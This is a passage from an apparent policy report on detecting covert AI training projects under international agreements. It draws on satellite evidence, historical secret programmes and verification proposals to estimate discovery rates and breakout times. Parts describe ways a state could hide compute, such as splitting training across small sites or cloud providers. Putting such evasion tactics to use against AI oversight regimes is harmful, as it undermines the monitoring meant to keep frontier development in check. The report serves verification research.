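The map's coverage of China is much less complete. Only three of its 86 sites were Chinese in September 2026, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which republishes Epoch AI's data. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), citing a research institute with links to the Chinese government, states that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024. The three on the map are probably among the larger ones, so they hold more than 1 per cent of China's compute.

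Part of the reason is that American local governments publish permits, which show how many generators a site will have and sometimes include blueprints. Many other governments put nothing online. Even at Horinger, the analysts had an official ceremony and a local government announcement, neither of which a secret project would provide. ChinaTalk guesses that Chinese surveillance, military and industrial AI together use about 45,000 H100e, but this is its least certain figure, because military use of AI "leaves essentially no public trace". At Horinger's power use per H100e, 45,000 would need about 120 MW.

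Looking for military connections would not narrow the search much either. Strider and SCSP found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centres had documented ties to the army, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. An analyst who treated every such tie as suspicious would have many commercial sites to check.

FAS doubts that satellites could find even the largest data centres without a tip, because the buildings may be too generic to pick out from a picture alone. The Mississippi search covered a single county, and China is about 5,000 times as big. Joshua Clymer got a more hopeful result with a program he built to classify buildings from satellite images. In a small sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, the largest of which used 3.2 MW.

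The research behind the 10,000 H100e threshold shows that a computer can tell large data centres from other buildings. But finding one hidden site also requires a very low false-alarm rate. The United States has about 6 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce about 600 false alarms. An intelligence service could check that many buildings, especially if it already had thermal images and power records, but an academic group probably couldn't.

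Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to their six main layers of verification. That seems right for a project with the computing power of 10,000 H100 equivalents, but too pessimistic for one with 1.5 million, which would use about 1,650 MW. Few industrial sites anywhere use that much power, and a government with its own satellites could examine all of them.

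### Many small sites instead of one large one

Size is a useful clue only if a project has to be in one place. Developers normally keep their chips together because the chips exchange a lot of data during training. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less data, so the groups can be far apart.

Models trained this way are growing but are still small by leading developers' standards. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A more recent model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion.

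Spreading training across many sites is also expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates from a simulation that training a model with roughly half of GPT-4's training compute over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as training it in one place. Efficiency falls further as the number of sites grows. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the extra cost for a frontier model could be higher or lower. Fast private cables would reduce it. One published design would link 23 data centres with 4,800 kilometres of cable and use a total of 10 gigawatts. This would get around the limits of local power grids, but each site would average more than 400 MW and would not be hard to see.

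Splitting a project into smaller sites makes it much harder to detect by size. Suppose a project needs as much useful work as 100,000 H100e could do in one building. If the whole threefold penalty came from needing more chips, it would use 300,000 H100e and about 330 MW instead of 110 MW. Spread over 30 sites, that is 11 MW at each, close to the size at which satellites stop detecting sites reliably. If outsiders had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. With a 2 per cent chance for each site, they would have a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one.

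Finding one small site would also prove less than finding a single large one. A building with 10,000 H100e could belong to a university or a small cloud company, and investigators might not be able to show that it was working with 29 others. They would have to look at its network traffic, purchases or staff.

A project that rented its chips might have no building to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a developer could split a training run among several cloud providers, none of which would see the whole run. This would be hard to spot unless the providers compared records, and satellites would not help.

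*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade if these methods keep improving. That is plausible for a project aiming at a fixed level of capability, but much less so for one that has to keep up with the leaders. If using scattered sites tripled the number of chips needed, matching Colossus 2 would take about 4.4 million H100e and 4,900 MW, which is more power than the three most power-hungry AI data centres on Epoch AI's map use together. The owner would also have to find staff, buildings and grid connections for hundreds of sites.

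## How long past secret programmes lasted, and what rate of discovery they imply

Secret programmes have lasted from about eighteen months to several decades before outsiders were sure they existed. Averaging over many cases gives a rough discovery rate, a starting point for estimating how long an AI project could stay hidden.

Most of the programmes described so far were exposed against their owners' wishes, so an average of those alone would underestimate how long secrets last. In three other cases the owner chose when to tell the public: an American stealth aircraft, an American spy satellite and South Africa's nuclear weapons.

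### Three secrets that ended with an announcement

In 1974, the US military began a programme to hide aircraft from radar. The programme started at the lowest grade of secrecy and moved to the highest in 1976 (Westwick 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*). By then the Soviet Union knew about the research because its analysts read American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*.

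The Air Force hid the F-117, the aircraft that came out of this work, more successfully. It decided in December 1978 to build the plane, first flew it in June 1981 and did not acknowledge it until November 1988. The base in the Nevada desert grew to 2,500 military staff and 1,000 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). New aircraft arrived at night inside transport planes, pilots trained after dark, and staff could not tell their families where they spent the week. The programme cost $6.56 billion, and only a few members of Congress knew about it.

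It is unclear when the Soviet Union became sure that the F-117 existed. The Pentagon announced in 1980 that it was developing stealth technology, but did not describe the aircraft. In *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988), written four months before the unveiling, the CIA judged that the Soviets "likely have a good understanding of U.S. stealth programs". The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* reports that one journalist wrote 40 per cent of the Western press reports cited in Soviet writing on stealth. But the press was often wrong. Published estimates of how large a later stealth bomber would look on radar ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre.

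President Eisenhower approved Corona, the first American spy satellite, in February 1958. As cover, the Air Force told the public that the launches belonged to a real research programme called Discoverer, which carried mice. About 300 people worked on Corona at the main contractor, Lockheed, and roughly 50 at each subcontractor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (1995). Most knew only about their own part. The satellites sent back film from August 1960 until May 1972, and the programme cost about $850 million.

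Aviation Week described a similar project within five months of the approval. The CIA's internal review, published in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007), concluded that the article mixed a few facts with speculation. The Soviet government soon assumed that American satellites were spying on it, and in 1962 it asked the United Nations to outlaw the practice. Its objections faded once it had its own spy satellites. The US admitted in October 1978 that it photographed other countries from space. Interested members of the public already knew this (Richelson, 2007, *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*). The US did not declassify Corona itself until 1995.

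The Kennedy administration also classified the details of every military space programme, so that the spy satellites would not stand out. A government with one secret data centre could copy this by classifying all of its data centres.

Rivals discovered South Africa's nuclear programme early but never found its bombs. Prime Minister John Vorster approved work on nuclear explosives in 1974. In 1977 the Soviet Union discovered the test site in the Kalahari, which convinced both superpowers that the country was working towards a weapon. The government denied it and kept enriching uranium at a publicly known plant near Pretoria. A few hundred people at a time worked on the weapons. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990, and engineers had taken the six bombs apart by mid-1991. De Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993.

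### Fourteen programmes compared

The table includes these cases, earlier ones, and Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which became covert after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. International inspectors largely missed it until 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*).

Times are in years, rounded to the nearest half-year where the dates allow. "At most" means a rival was convinced by then, and perhaps well before. "Owner" means the owner revealed the programme without being forced to by a rival's discovery.

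| Programme | Start | Approximate size | Until a rival's confident assessment | Until public exposure | Main detection route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1939 | 9,000 people | 4 at most | 35 | Soviet agent |
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 125,000 people | 2 at most | 3 (owner) | Soviet agents |
| Corona | 1958 | 300 people at Lockheed, $850 million | 4 at most | 37 (owner) | Deduction and the press |
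| Biopreparat | 1974 | 30,000 people | 15 | 18 | Defector |
| South African bomb | 1974 | A few hundred people | 3 | 19 (owner) | Satellites |
| F-117 | 1978 | 3,500 people at its base, $6.56 billion | 9.5 at most | 10 (owner) | The press |
| Iraqi bomb | 1981 | Several thousand people | 10 | 10 | Inspections after a war |
| Libyan centrifuges | 1997 | 10,000 centrifuges ordered | 6 | 6.5 | Informant and purchases |
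| Al Kibar | 2001 | One reactor | 6 | 7 | Hacked computer |
| Natanz | 2001 | One large plant | 1.5 | 1.5 | Satellites and purchases |
| NSA warrantless monitoring | 2001 | Part of an agency of 30,000 | Unknown | 4 | Staff |
| Fordow | 2006 | One plant in tunnels | 3 | 3.5 | Several, including satellites |
| PRISM | 2007 | Part of the same agency | Unknown | 6 | Contractor |
| Yongbyon centrifuge hall | 2009 | 2,000 centrifuges | 1.5 (owner) | 1.5 (owner) | None, North Korea showed it |

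Size alone does not predict how long these programmes stayed secret. Soviet agents were inside the Manhattan Project within two years, but Biopreparat, with 30,000 people, stayed secret for 15 years.

### From the table to a yearly rate

If programmes face a constant discovery rate r, the best estimate of it is

r = number of discoveries ÷ total years that the programmes were hidden

The median time to discovery, by which observers would find half of all programmes, is 0.69/r, because exp(−rt) equals one half when rt is 0.69. Grimes also assumed a constant risk, but for each person who knows a secret rather than each programme.

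The rate of discovery by rivals excludes the two NSA programmes, because nobody has published when a foreign service learned of them. The other 12 were hidden from rivals for a total of 65.5 years, and rivals discovered 11 of them. That gives a rate of 11/65.5, or 0.17 a year, and a median time to discovery of 4.1 years. This agrees well with the table, where about half of the rivals were convinced within four years. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the total counts the "at most" times in full.

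A programme that ended undiscovered adds its years to the sum but nothing to the number of discoveries, because outsiders had all of those years to find it and failed. The public sum includes 14 years for Corona and 17 for South Africa, up to the end of each programme. Bletchley Park adds only six, because its wartime work ended long before the book that exposed it. The Manhattan Project, the F-117 and the Yongbyon hall add the years until their owners announced them. An admission that followed a rival's discovery, such as Russia's or Libya's, counts as a discovery.

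By this count, the public discovered eight programmes in a combined 108 years of secrecy, which gives a rate of 0.074 discoveries a year and a median time to discovery of 9.3 years. Leaving out the six programmes that the public never discovered would roughly halve the median, to 4.9 years, because the same eight discoveries would be spread over only 56.5 years.

Both results depend heavily on a few cases.

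| Cases counted | Rivals: rate | Rivals: median | Public: rate | Public: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.17 | 4.1 years | 0.074 | 9.3 years |
| Without the two longest | 0.22 | 3.1 years | 0.096 | 7.2 years |
| Without the three longest | 0.26 | 2.7 years | 0.12 | 5.8 years |
| Without the three quickest discoveries | 0.14 | 5.1 years | 0.051 | 14 years |

Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if these programmes were a fair sample, the 90 per cent range for the discovery rate would be about 0.09 to 0.28 based on the 11 discoveries, and about 0.04 to 0.13 based on the eight made by the public.

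The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists that advised the Pentagon, reached a similar figure by judgement. It guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for "perhaps five years" on average, which corresponds to a rate of 0.2 per year. It also warned against relying on secrecy for more than one year where the information was vital. The panel was considering technical details, not the existence of whole projects, and its members included physicists who thought the government classified far too much.

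Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, thought secrets could last longer. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* quotes him as saying that the argument that no secret keeps for long "flies in the face of the facts". His example was the years of American work on detecting submarines, which stayed secret until the country needed it. At a rate of 0.17 a year, about one programme in six would come to light in the first year and nearly one in five would still be hidden after ten, which is consistent with both experiences.

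### What the table gets wrong

The most serious bias is that the table omits programmes nobody ever found. Adding three such programmes, each hidden from rivals for 15 years, would lower the rivals' rate from 0.17 to 0.10 and raise the median to about seven years. Such programmes are plausible, given that South Africa's bombs are public knowledge only because its government decided to talk about them.

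Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure by the strongest inspection systems for nuclear agreements, but an older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The associated weapons programmes all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. The absence of known failures by the strongest systems is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few countries are known to have tested them and this record, too, would omit any successful cheating.

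The sample favours famous programmes, which biases the estimated rate of discovery in both directions. Historians write about Bletchley Park because its secret lasted so long, and about Natanz because its exposure started a crisis. The sample probably also omits projects that a rival discovered after, say, six months and quietly persuaded the owner to drop. Including more of these would raise the estimated rate.

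Start dates are often disputable. Counting Fordow from 2002 instead of 2006 barely changes the rivals' discovery rate. Dating Iran's enrichment effort from 1985, when the secret programme began, instead of from the construction of Natanz would lower the rate to 0.14. Starting the stealth case with the research of 1974, which the Soviets knew about within a year, would raise the rate to 0.19. The end point can matter as much. The Soviet government publicly accused South Africa in 1977, and treating that as exposure would shorten the median time to public exposure from 9.3 years to 7.2.

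Observers have also varied in how hard they looked and what tools they had. The rivals' rate is 0.15 for programmes that began before 1991 and 0.22 for the five later nuclear programmes in the table. Better satellites and closer attention after the failure in Iraq could explain the increase, but the later figure is based on only four discoveries, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Allison and Herzog argue that detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis, while the means of hiding a weapons programme improve steadily with commercial technology. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to wider inspection rights, and the exposure of the Khan network led to better analysis of trade data. Their model gives detection a starting score of 50 and concealment 20, which they chose to represent an initial advantage for detection and did not measure. If they are right about the pattern,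 the discovery rate for a project that begins today could fall slowly for years until a crisis raised it again.

The rate also changes during a project's life. Rivals found Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar before any of them was operating, which suggests that construction is the riskiest period. Suppose the rate is 0.3 a year during two years of construction and 0.1 afterwards. The chance of staying hidden for five years is then

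exp(−(0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3)) = 41 per cent

A constant rate of 0.17 gives almost the same answer, 43 per cent. After ten years, the constant rate gives 18 per cent rather than 25. An average rate therefore works reasonably well for the first few years but underestimates how long a project can stay secret once construction is finished.

### Why the detection routes do not simply add up

Adding up a separate rate for each detection route would be misleading, because the routes are not independent. At Al Kibar and Natanz, evidence from one route helped analysts interpret evidence from another, and without one of those pieces they might not have discovered the site.

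An invented example shows how large the error can be. In it, satellites find a secret site unaided at a rate of 0.02 a year, tips from spies arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, and satellites take two years on average to confirm a tip. The average site then stays secret for ten years, and satellites make every final identification. An analyst who looked only at that final step would credit satellites with a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, but a project that leaked no tips would stay secret for 50 years on average.

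An AI project that replaced many of its researchers with AI agents might gain more secrecy than the rate of leaks alone would suggest, because satellite analysts would also get fewer hints about where to look.

### Which programmes most resemble an AI project

The nuclear plants of the 2000s are the closest match. Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar and the Libyan programme all needed special equipment and large or unusual sites, and intelligence services were already watching the countries that built them. A covert data centre would share all these features and use far more electricity than a centrifuge plant.

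Most of the differences between these past programmes and a secret AI project would make the AI project easier to hide. A covert data centre's purpose would be harder to recognise than a reactor's. Iran, Syria and Libya also depended more on foreign suppliers than China would, and had weaker counter-intelligence than China or the United States.

Biopreparat is the best example of a great power hiding a large programme behind a legitimate industry, and it lasted 15 years. One case cannot establish a rate of discovery, but this one is a good reason to take slow estimates seriously. The secret chip laboratory in Shenzhen might be an even better comparison if outsiders knew when the work began and when foreign intelligence services learned of it.

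The other cases are less useful. Bletchley Park did not need as much power as a city. Corona and the F-117 were American projects, and the US trade press regularly covered secret programmes. The government also cared more about protecting their technical details than about hiding their existence. Iraq's programme was discovered only because the country lost a war.

### A range for two sizes of project

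The estimates below are this report's own calculations. They apply to one project with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips and another with that of one million. With efficient chips, the smaller project would need about 110 megawatts and the larger about 1,100. The larger project's compute is also about one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China through 2025, so its owner would probably need legally purchased or domestic chips as well as smuggled ones.

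The calculation makes these assumptions:

- The clock starts when construction begins.
- The project occupies one new site, and its owner is a capable state that works hard to hide it.
- At least one rival with good satellites and spies is already looking for such projects.
- No agreement gives inspectors access.
- The discovery rate is constant.
- For the smaller project, a rival's rate is 0.2 a year, close to the figure for the five later nuclear programmes. The low value of 0.1 allows for three long programmes that nobody found. The high value of 0.4 is roughly the rate for Natanz and Fordow alone.
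- Ten times as much compute triples the rate.
- The public's rate is 44 per cent of a rival's, as it is in the table of past programmes.

| | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's discovery rate per year | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 0.6 (0.3 to 1.2) |
| Median time to a rival's confident assessment | 3.5 years (1.7 to 7) | 1.2 years (0.6 to 2.3) |
| Chance that no rival is convinced after 2 years | 67% (45 to 82%) | 30% (9 to 55%) |
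| Chance that no rival is convinced after 5 years | 37% (14 to 61%) | 5% (0.2 to 22%) |
| Median time to public exposure | 8 years (4 to 16) | 2.6 years (1.3 to 5) |

The weakest assumption is that the discovery rate triples when the number of chips grows tenfold. The rate would grow tenfold if each chip added its own independent risk of discovery, and would not change if only the owner's discipline mattered. Tripling is roughly midway between these extremes on a multiplicative scale. Past programmes offer little support for any particular factor, but the physical evidence favours some increase, since a larger data centre has fewer similar sites to hide among.

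More staff would also raise the risk of discovery. In the formulas that FAS describes, the chance of a leak grows in proportion to the number of people who know. The chance that someone overhears careless talk between colleagues may grow with the square of that number. A project with twice the staff would then have two to four times the risk from these sources. If size is irrelevant, the smaller project's figures apply to both.

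The ranges reflect different choices of historical cases and don't account for every way the comparison could fail. A project hidden inside a declared data centre, or spread over dozens of small sites, could stay hidden longer than the table indicates, but a disillusioned engineer could expose either project in its first month.

Construction takes up part of the time before discovery. The largest AI data centres take almost two years to build, and by then there would be about a 70 per cent chance that a rival was convinced the million-chip project existed. A state that built as fast as the owner of Colossus 2 could have the smaller project running within a year. There would be about an 82 per cent chance that no rival was convinced by then, and an even chance of at least another three and a half years of work after that.

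## What the answer means for agreements that ban undeclared AI training

A state that could keep a 100,000-chip project hidden for three or four years would defeat some agreements but not others. Which ones depends on the *breakout time*, the time a cheating party needs to reach the capability that the agreement forbids. The other parties have to find the project early enough to respond before then.

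### Discovery before breakout

If observers find hidden projects at a constant rate r, and a project needs T years to break out, the chance that they find it in time is

1 − exp(−rT)

Governments also need time to check the evidence, negotiate and act. If that takes six months, observers have T minus half a year to detect the project. The table uses a rate of 0.5 a year, between the earlier estimates for a project with 100,000 H100e (0.2) and one with a million (0.6).

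| Breakout time | Found before breakout | Found at least six months before breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 0% |
| 2 years | 63% | 53% |
| 5 years | 92% | 89% |

Faster AI progress makes the same monitoring less useful because it shortens the breakout time. Suppose a hidden stock of chips would need five years to reach a forbidden capability with today's algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a project that starts a year from now with the same chips would need 20 months, and one that starts in two years would need less than seven. If the discovery rate stayed at 0.5 a year, the chance of timely discovery would fall from 92 per cent to 57 per cent and then to 24 per cent. To keep it at 92 per cent for the project that starts in two years, inspectors would have to raise the discovery rate to 4.5 a year.

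Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. Ordinary progress would take nearly two years to achieve the same reduction. Their draft treaty would therefore let the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately, for up to 30 days, before the US and China had to approve the change.

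Secrecy matters less to a government that is willing to cheat openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with large, legal data centres could leave the treaty and quickly begin the AI development it bans. If the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their treaty keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters, but it might refuse.

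### What nuclear inspectors missed

The IAEA decides how often to inspect a declared nuclear site by estimating the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. According to Baker, the interval between inspections is one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, inspectors aim for at least a 90 per cent chance of catching a diversion. If they achieve that every month, their discovery rate is about 28 a year, compared with about 0.22 a year for rivals who found the secret nuclear plants of the 2000s.

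Even the one-month interval may be too long. Critics say that modern equipment can enrich uranium much faster than was possible when the agency set its goals.

States that wanted a bomb mostly avoided the inspected sites. Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from an inspected facility. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while the same inspection agreements were in force. Iraq put part of its programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and it was close to a weapon when defeat in the Gulf War exposed the work in 1991.

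Experts say the agreements had this gap partly because negotiators expected national intelligence services to find secret plants and report them. Many also thought that most states could not build the whole chain of plants needed for a weapon alone, and that no government would accept inspectors who could go anywhere. Baker notes that experts give little evidence for these explanations. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but in practice it needed credible evidence of a violation first. It did not carry out a special inspection at Al Kibar even after Israel had bombed the reactor there.

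The discovery in Iraq led the IAEA to start using powers it already had, such as taking dust and soil samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. In 1997 it also led the agency's board to approve the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. A state that accepts the protocol has to declare more of its nuclear industry, including centrifuge factories, and inspectors can ask to take samples anywhere in the country. But the protocol applies only in states that have agreed to it, so a government with something to hide could decline.

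Baker found no known case of a state building a secret plant to make bomb material while the protocol was in force. In Iran, inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites during that time. But the system is slow. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with the protocol for undeclared material or activities.

The IAEA also still relies on intelligence services. It has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states, and in three of them it began mainly because an intelligence service had tipped it off. Baker found no state where the agency's own procedures were the main reason it began investigating.

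An AI agreement that monitored only declared data centres would probably push cheating into undeclared ones in the same way. Inspectors would have no equivalent of uranium dust to look for, but they would have far fewer chip suppliers to watch than uranium sources. Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system with enough legal authority to expand quickly. This is good advice because the IAEA needed a near-disaster and then a new agreement with each state to close its largest gap.

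### Four plans for finding undeclared compute

Researchers have published several plans for verifying an AI agreement, and four of them treat undeclared compute quite differently.

| Plan | Main ways to find undeclared compute | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers of verification (2025) | Staff and intelligence services | Devices on declared chips will not reveal the project |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Chip records, intelligence and inspections | The project can train models above the limit |
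| Plan A (2026) | Chip records and intelligence | Open projects stay ahead because they have far more compute |
| 28 mechanisms for research restrictions (2026) | Staff and intelligence services | Limits on compute still slow large-scale work |

Baker and colleagues intend each of their six layers to be able to verify compliance by itself. That goal is ambitious for hidden data centres, where the three hardware layers would help only if inspectors had already accounted for nearly every chip.

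Governments would need little preparation to use the three layers that rely on people, but Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. The value of interviews depends on how well the people in on the secret can lie, and one government may not believe another's intelligence reports. If nobody talks and the spies find nothing, the best remaining evidence may be a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself.

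The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Within 120 days, owners would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. The table shows how quickly hidden clusters of different sizes could exceed the 10^24 limit, and how soon the authorities would aim to find them.

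| Cluster (H100e) | Time to exceed the ban | Target for registering such clusters | Usefulness of satellites to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

At a discovery rate of 0.5 a year, observers would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding a 1,000-chip cluster in the 12 days its training run would take, so they would have to find the chips before the run started. The treaty therefore depends heavily on chip accounting and sales records, which Scher and colleagues rate as very useful for clusters of every size. A single run just above the limit would not produce superintelligence, so breakout would take longer than 12 days.

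If the records failed, the parties could use challenge inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. The draft allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country. In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, analysts flagged about 50 innocent sites and had a 90 per cent chance of flagging the covert one. Inspecting 20 of the flagged sites at random would give about a 35 per cent chance of finding the project in the first year. Within three years inspectors could visit every flagged site, which would raise the chance to 90 per cent if the owner had not moved the chips.

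The draft requires every member of the treaty's executive council to consent to an inspection, which is a serious weakness because the council would start with two members, the US and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, and they are the two countries most capable of a large covert project. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would then have only its own intelligence, sanctions and, as a last resort, the sabotage or military strikes that the draft permits.

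The treaty banning chemical weapons gives a suspected state no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Yet Scher notes that no member had used the procedure as of June 2026. A right to inspect may deter cheating without anyone using it, but governments might also be reluctant to accuse each other.

Plan A relies instead on a hidden project being slow. Even at a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, the project in its scenario would have a 75 per cent chance of being found within the 14 years it needs. That advantage would disappear if the project needed only two or three years.

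The 28 mechanisms in Scher's later paper are meant for a ban on research, where the physical evidence is weakest. Eight target covert projects. Scher informally ranks whistleblowing first among these, then spying on people and organisations already considered risky, then searching for unknown ones. Interviews and international search warrants come next. Public orders from national leaders to obey the ban, lie detectors, and sting operations in which officials offer researchers jobs on a fake secret project rank lower.

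Nearly all ways to detect secret research on algorithms depend on people, because much of this research needs so few chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of about eight H100s. But a covert team would eventually need more chips to test which of its ideas also work at a large scale.

Scher also guesses that a legal ban would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. A cut that large would lengthen the breakout time even if nobody caught the researchers who carried on. The guess applies better to companies and universities than to a government project whose staff have no reason to fear prosecution at home.

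### Secret work in declared data centres

The discovery rate could be much higher in a data centre that inspectors already know about. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some declared jobs to check that the results match. They could also limit the speed of the links between chips, so that the owner could run existing models but would struggle to train a large new one. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

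Scher suggests using an AI system to read a developer's code and report only possible violations, which would protect the developer's other secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system received all of the code and that nobody had tricked it.

If inspectors could match the nuclear goal of a 90 per cent chance of detection each month, a company that broke a 90-day rule would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping notice. Inspectors cannot yet promise this, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the hardware methods until researchers have developed and tested them much further.

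### False alarms and years without findings

More sensitive monitoring will also produce more false alarms. In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. Analysts suspected that it would house a nuclear reactor or a plutonium plant. North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit, but let American inspectors in after the US promised food aid. In May 1999 the inspectors found empty tunnels unsuitable for a reactor.

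The inspection settled the question about the tunnels but did not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea. The country was apparently getting centrifuge technology from the Khan network at around the same time. The nine months between the newspaper report and the visit would also have been long enough to remove a large number of AI chips, which are much easier to move than a reactor.

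Inspections in Iraq did not prevent a war over weapons that did not exist. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The US and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Because of Iraq's deception before 1991, many officials treated a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

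A lack of evidence should reduce suspicion, by an amount that depends on how good the search is. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has a covert AI project. If the project exists and the discovery rate is 0.5 a year, it has a 61 per cent chance of staying hidden for the first year. If it doesn't exist, nobody will find it. After a year without findings, the chance that it exists is

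(0.2 × 0.61) ÷ (0.2 × 0.61 + 0.8) = 13 per cent

| Discovery rate per year | Suspicion at the start | After 1 year without findings | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 3% | Under 0.01% |

If a search is weak, finding nothing for a year is very little evidence that no secret programme exists. A government that starts out nearly certain that there is one will also change its mind slowly. An official who was 90 per cent sure would still be about 85 per cent sure after three months of fruitless searching at a rate of 2 a year. The table leaves out the chance that the rival starts a new project later, so in practice suspicion would never fall to zero.

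Governments could resolve some false alarms by asking each other about them. MIRI's draft would require a suspected country to acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer within five days. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) wrote in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi might discuss a channel for AI incidents at a summit in Shenzhen. People often suggest modelling it on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which a US–Soviet agreement created in 1987 and which operate around the clock. Such a channel could help clear up a misunderstanding about a new data centre, but a government that was hiding one would lie.

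### How much assurance is enough

Neither better instruments nor more inspections can prove that no covert project exists, so each government has to decide how much doubt it will accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a warning from the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the US wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the two sides never agreed on one. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check.

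Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 suspicious tremors occurred each year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who investigated three at random would have a 15 per cent chance of catching that year's test, and investigating seven would raise the chance to 35 per cent. Over five years of cheating, the chance of catching at least one test would be 56 per cent with three inspections a year and 88 per cent with seven. Governments could reasonably have disagreed about whether either figure was high enough.

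Daley argues that AI could make this problem worse, because solving one part of it aggravates another. Inspectors who see more of a data centre can provide more assurance, but may also learn secrets that would help a rival. If the parties hide those secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more inspections. Better AI tools would help inspectors find violations, but also work out things the host never agreed to reveal.

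Daley therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which the US and China could keep training but would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Even this would appeal to both only if they doubted that a small lead could become permanent, since the country in the lead would have little reason to warn the other if it expected to win outright.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst, worries about governments that demand too much of verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), he and James McKeon advise AI researchers not to design verification around the worst case. They argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and that fear of a surprise attack persists in American planning. They describe the IAEA's main task as the timely detection of significant quantities of diverted nuclear material, which is much more achievable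 than detecting every gram.

Daley and Panda differ in emphasis, but both treat the acceptable level of doubt as a political choice. Panda's advice suits agreements, such as a 90-day wait or an exchange of warnings, that can survive a few violations. It is harder to apply to a ban on superintelligence. If a single breakout anywhere could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues think, a 10 per cent chance of missing one is very bad.

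Even then, a government should compare the agreement with the alternative. If rejecting an imperfect ban would lead several countries to race openly to build superintelligence, the ban could still be much safer. Insisting on verification that no inspection system can provide would lead to the same result as in 1963, when the hardest activity to verify was left unrestricted.

### When an imperfect chance of discovery deters

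Inspectors do not have to catch every violation if the prospect of discovery persuades governments not to try. Let p be the chance that others find a project and stop it in time, G what the government would gain if it succeeded, and L what it would lose if caught. On average, cheating does not pay if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

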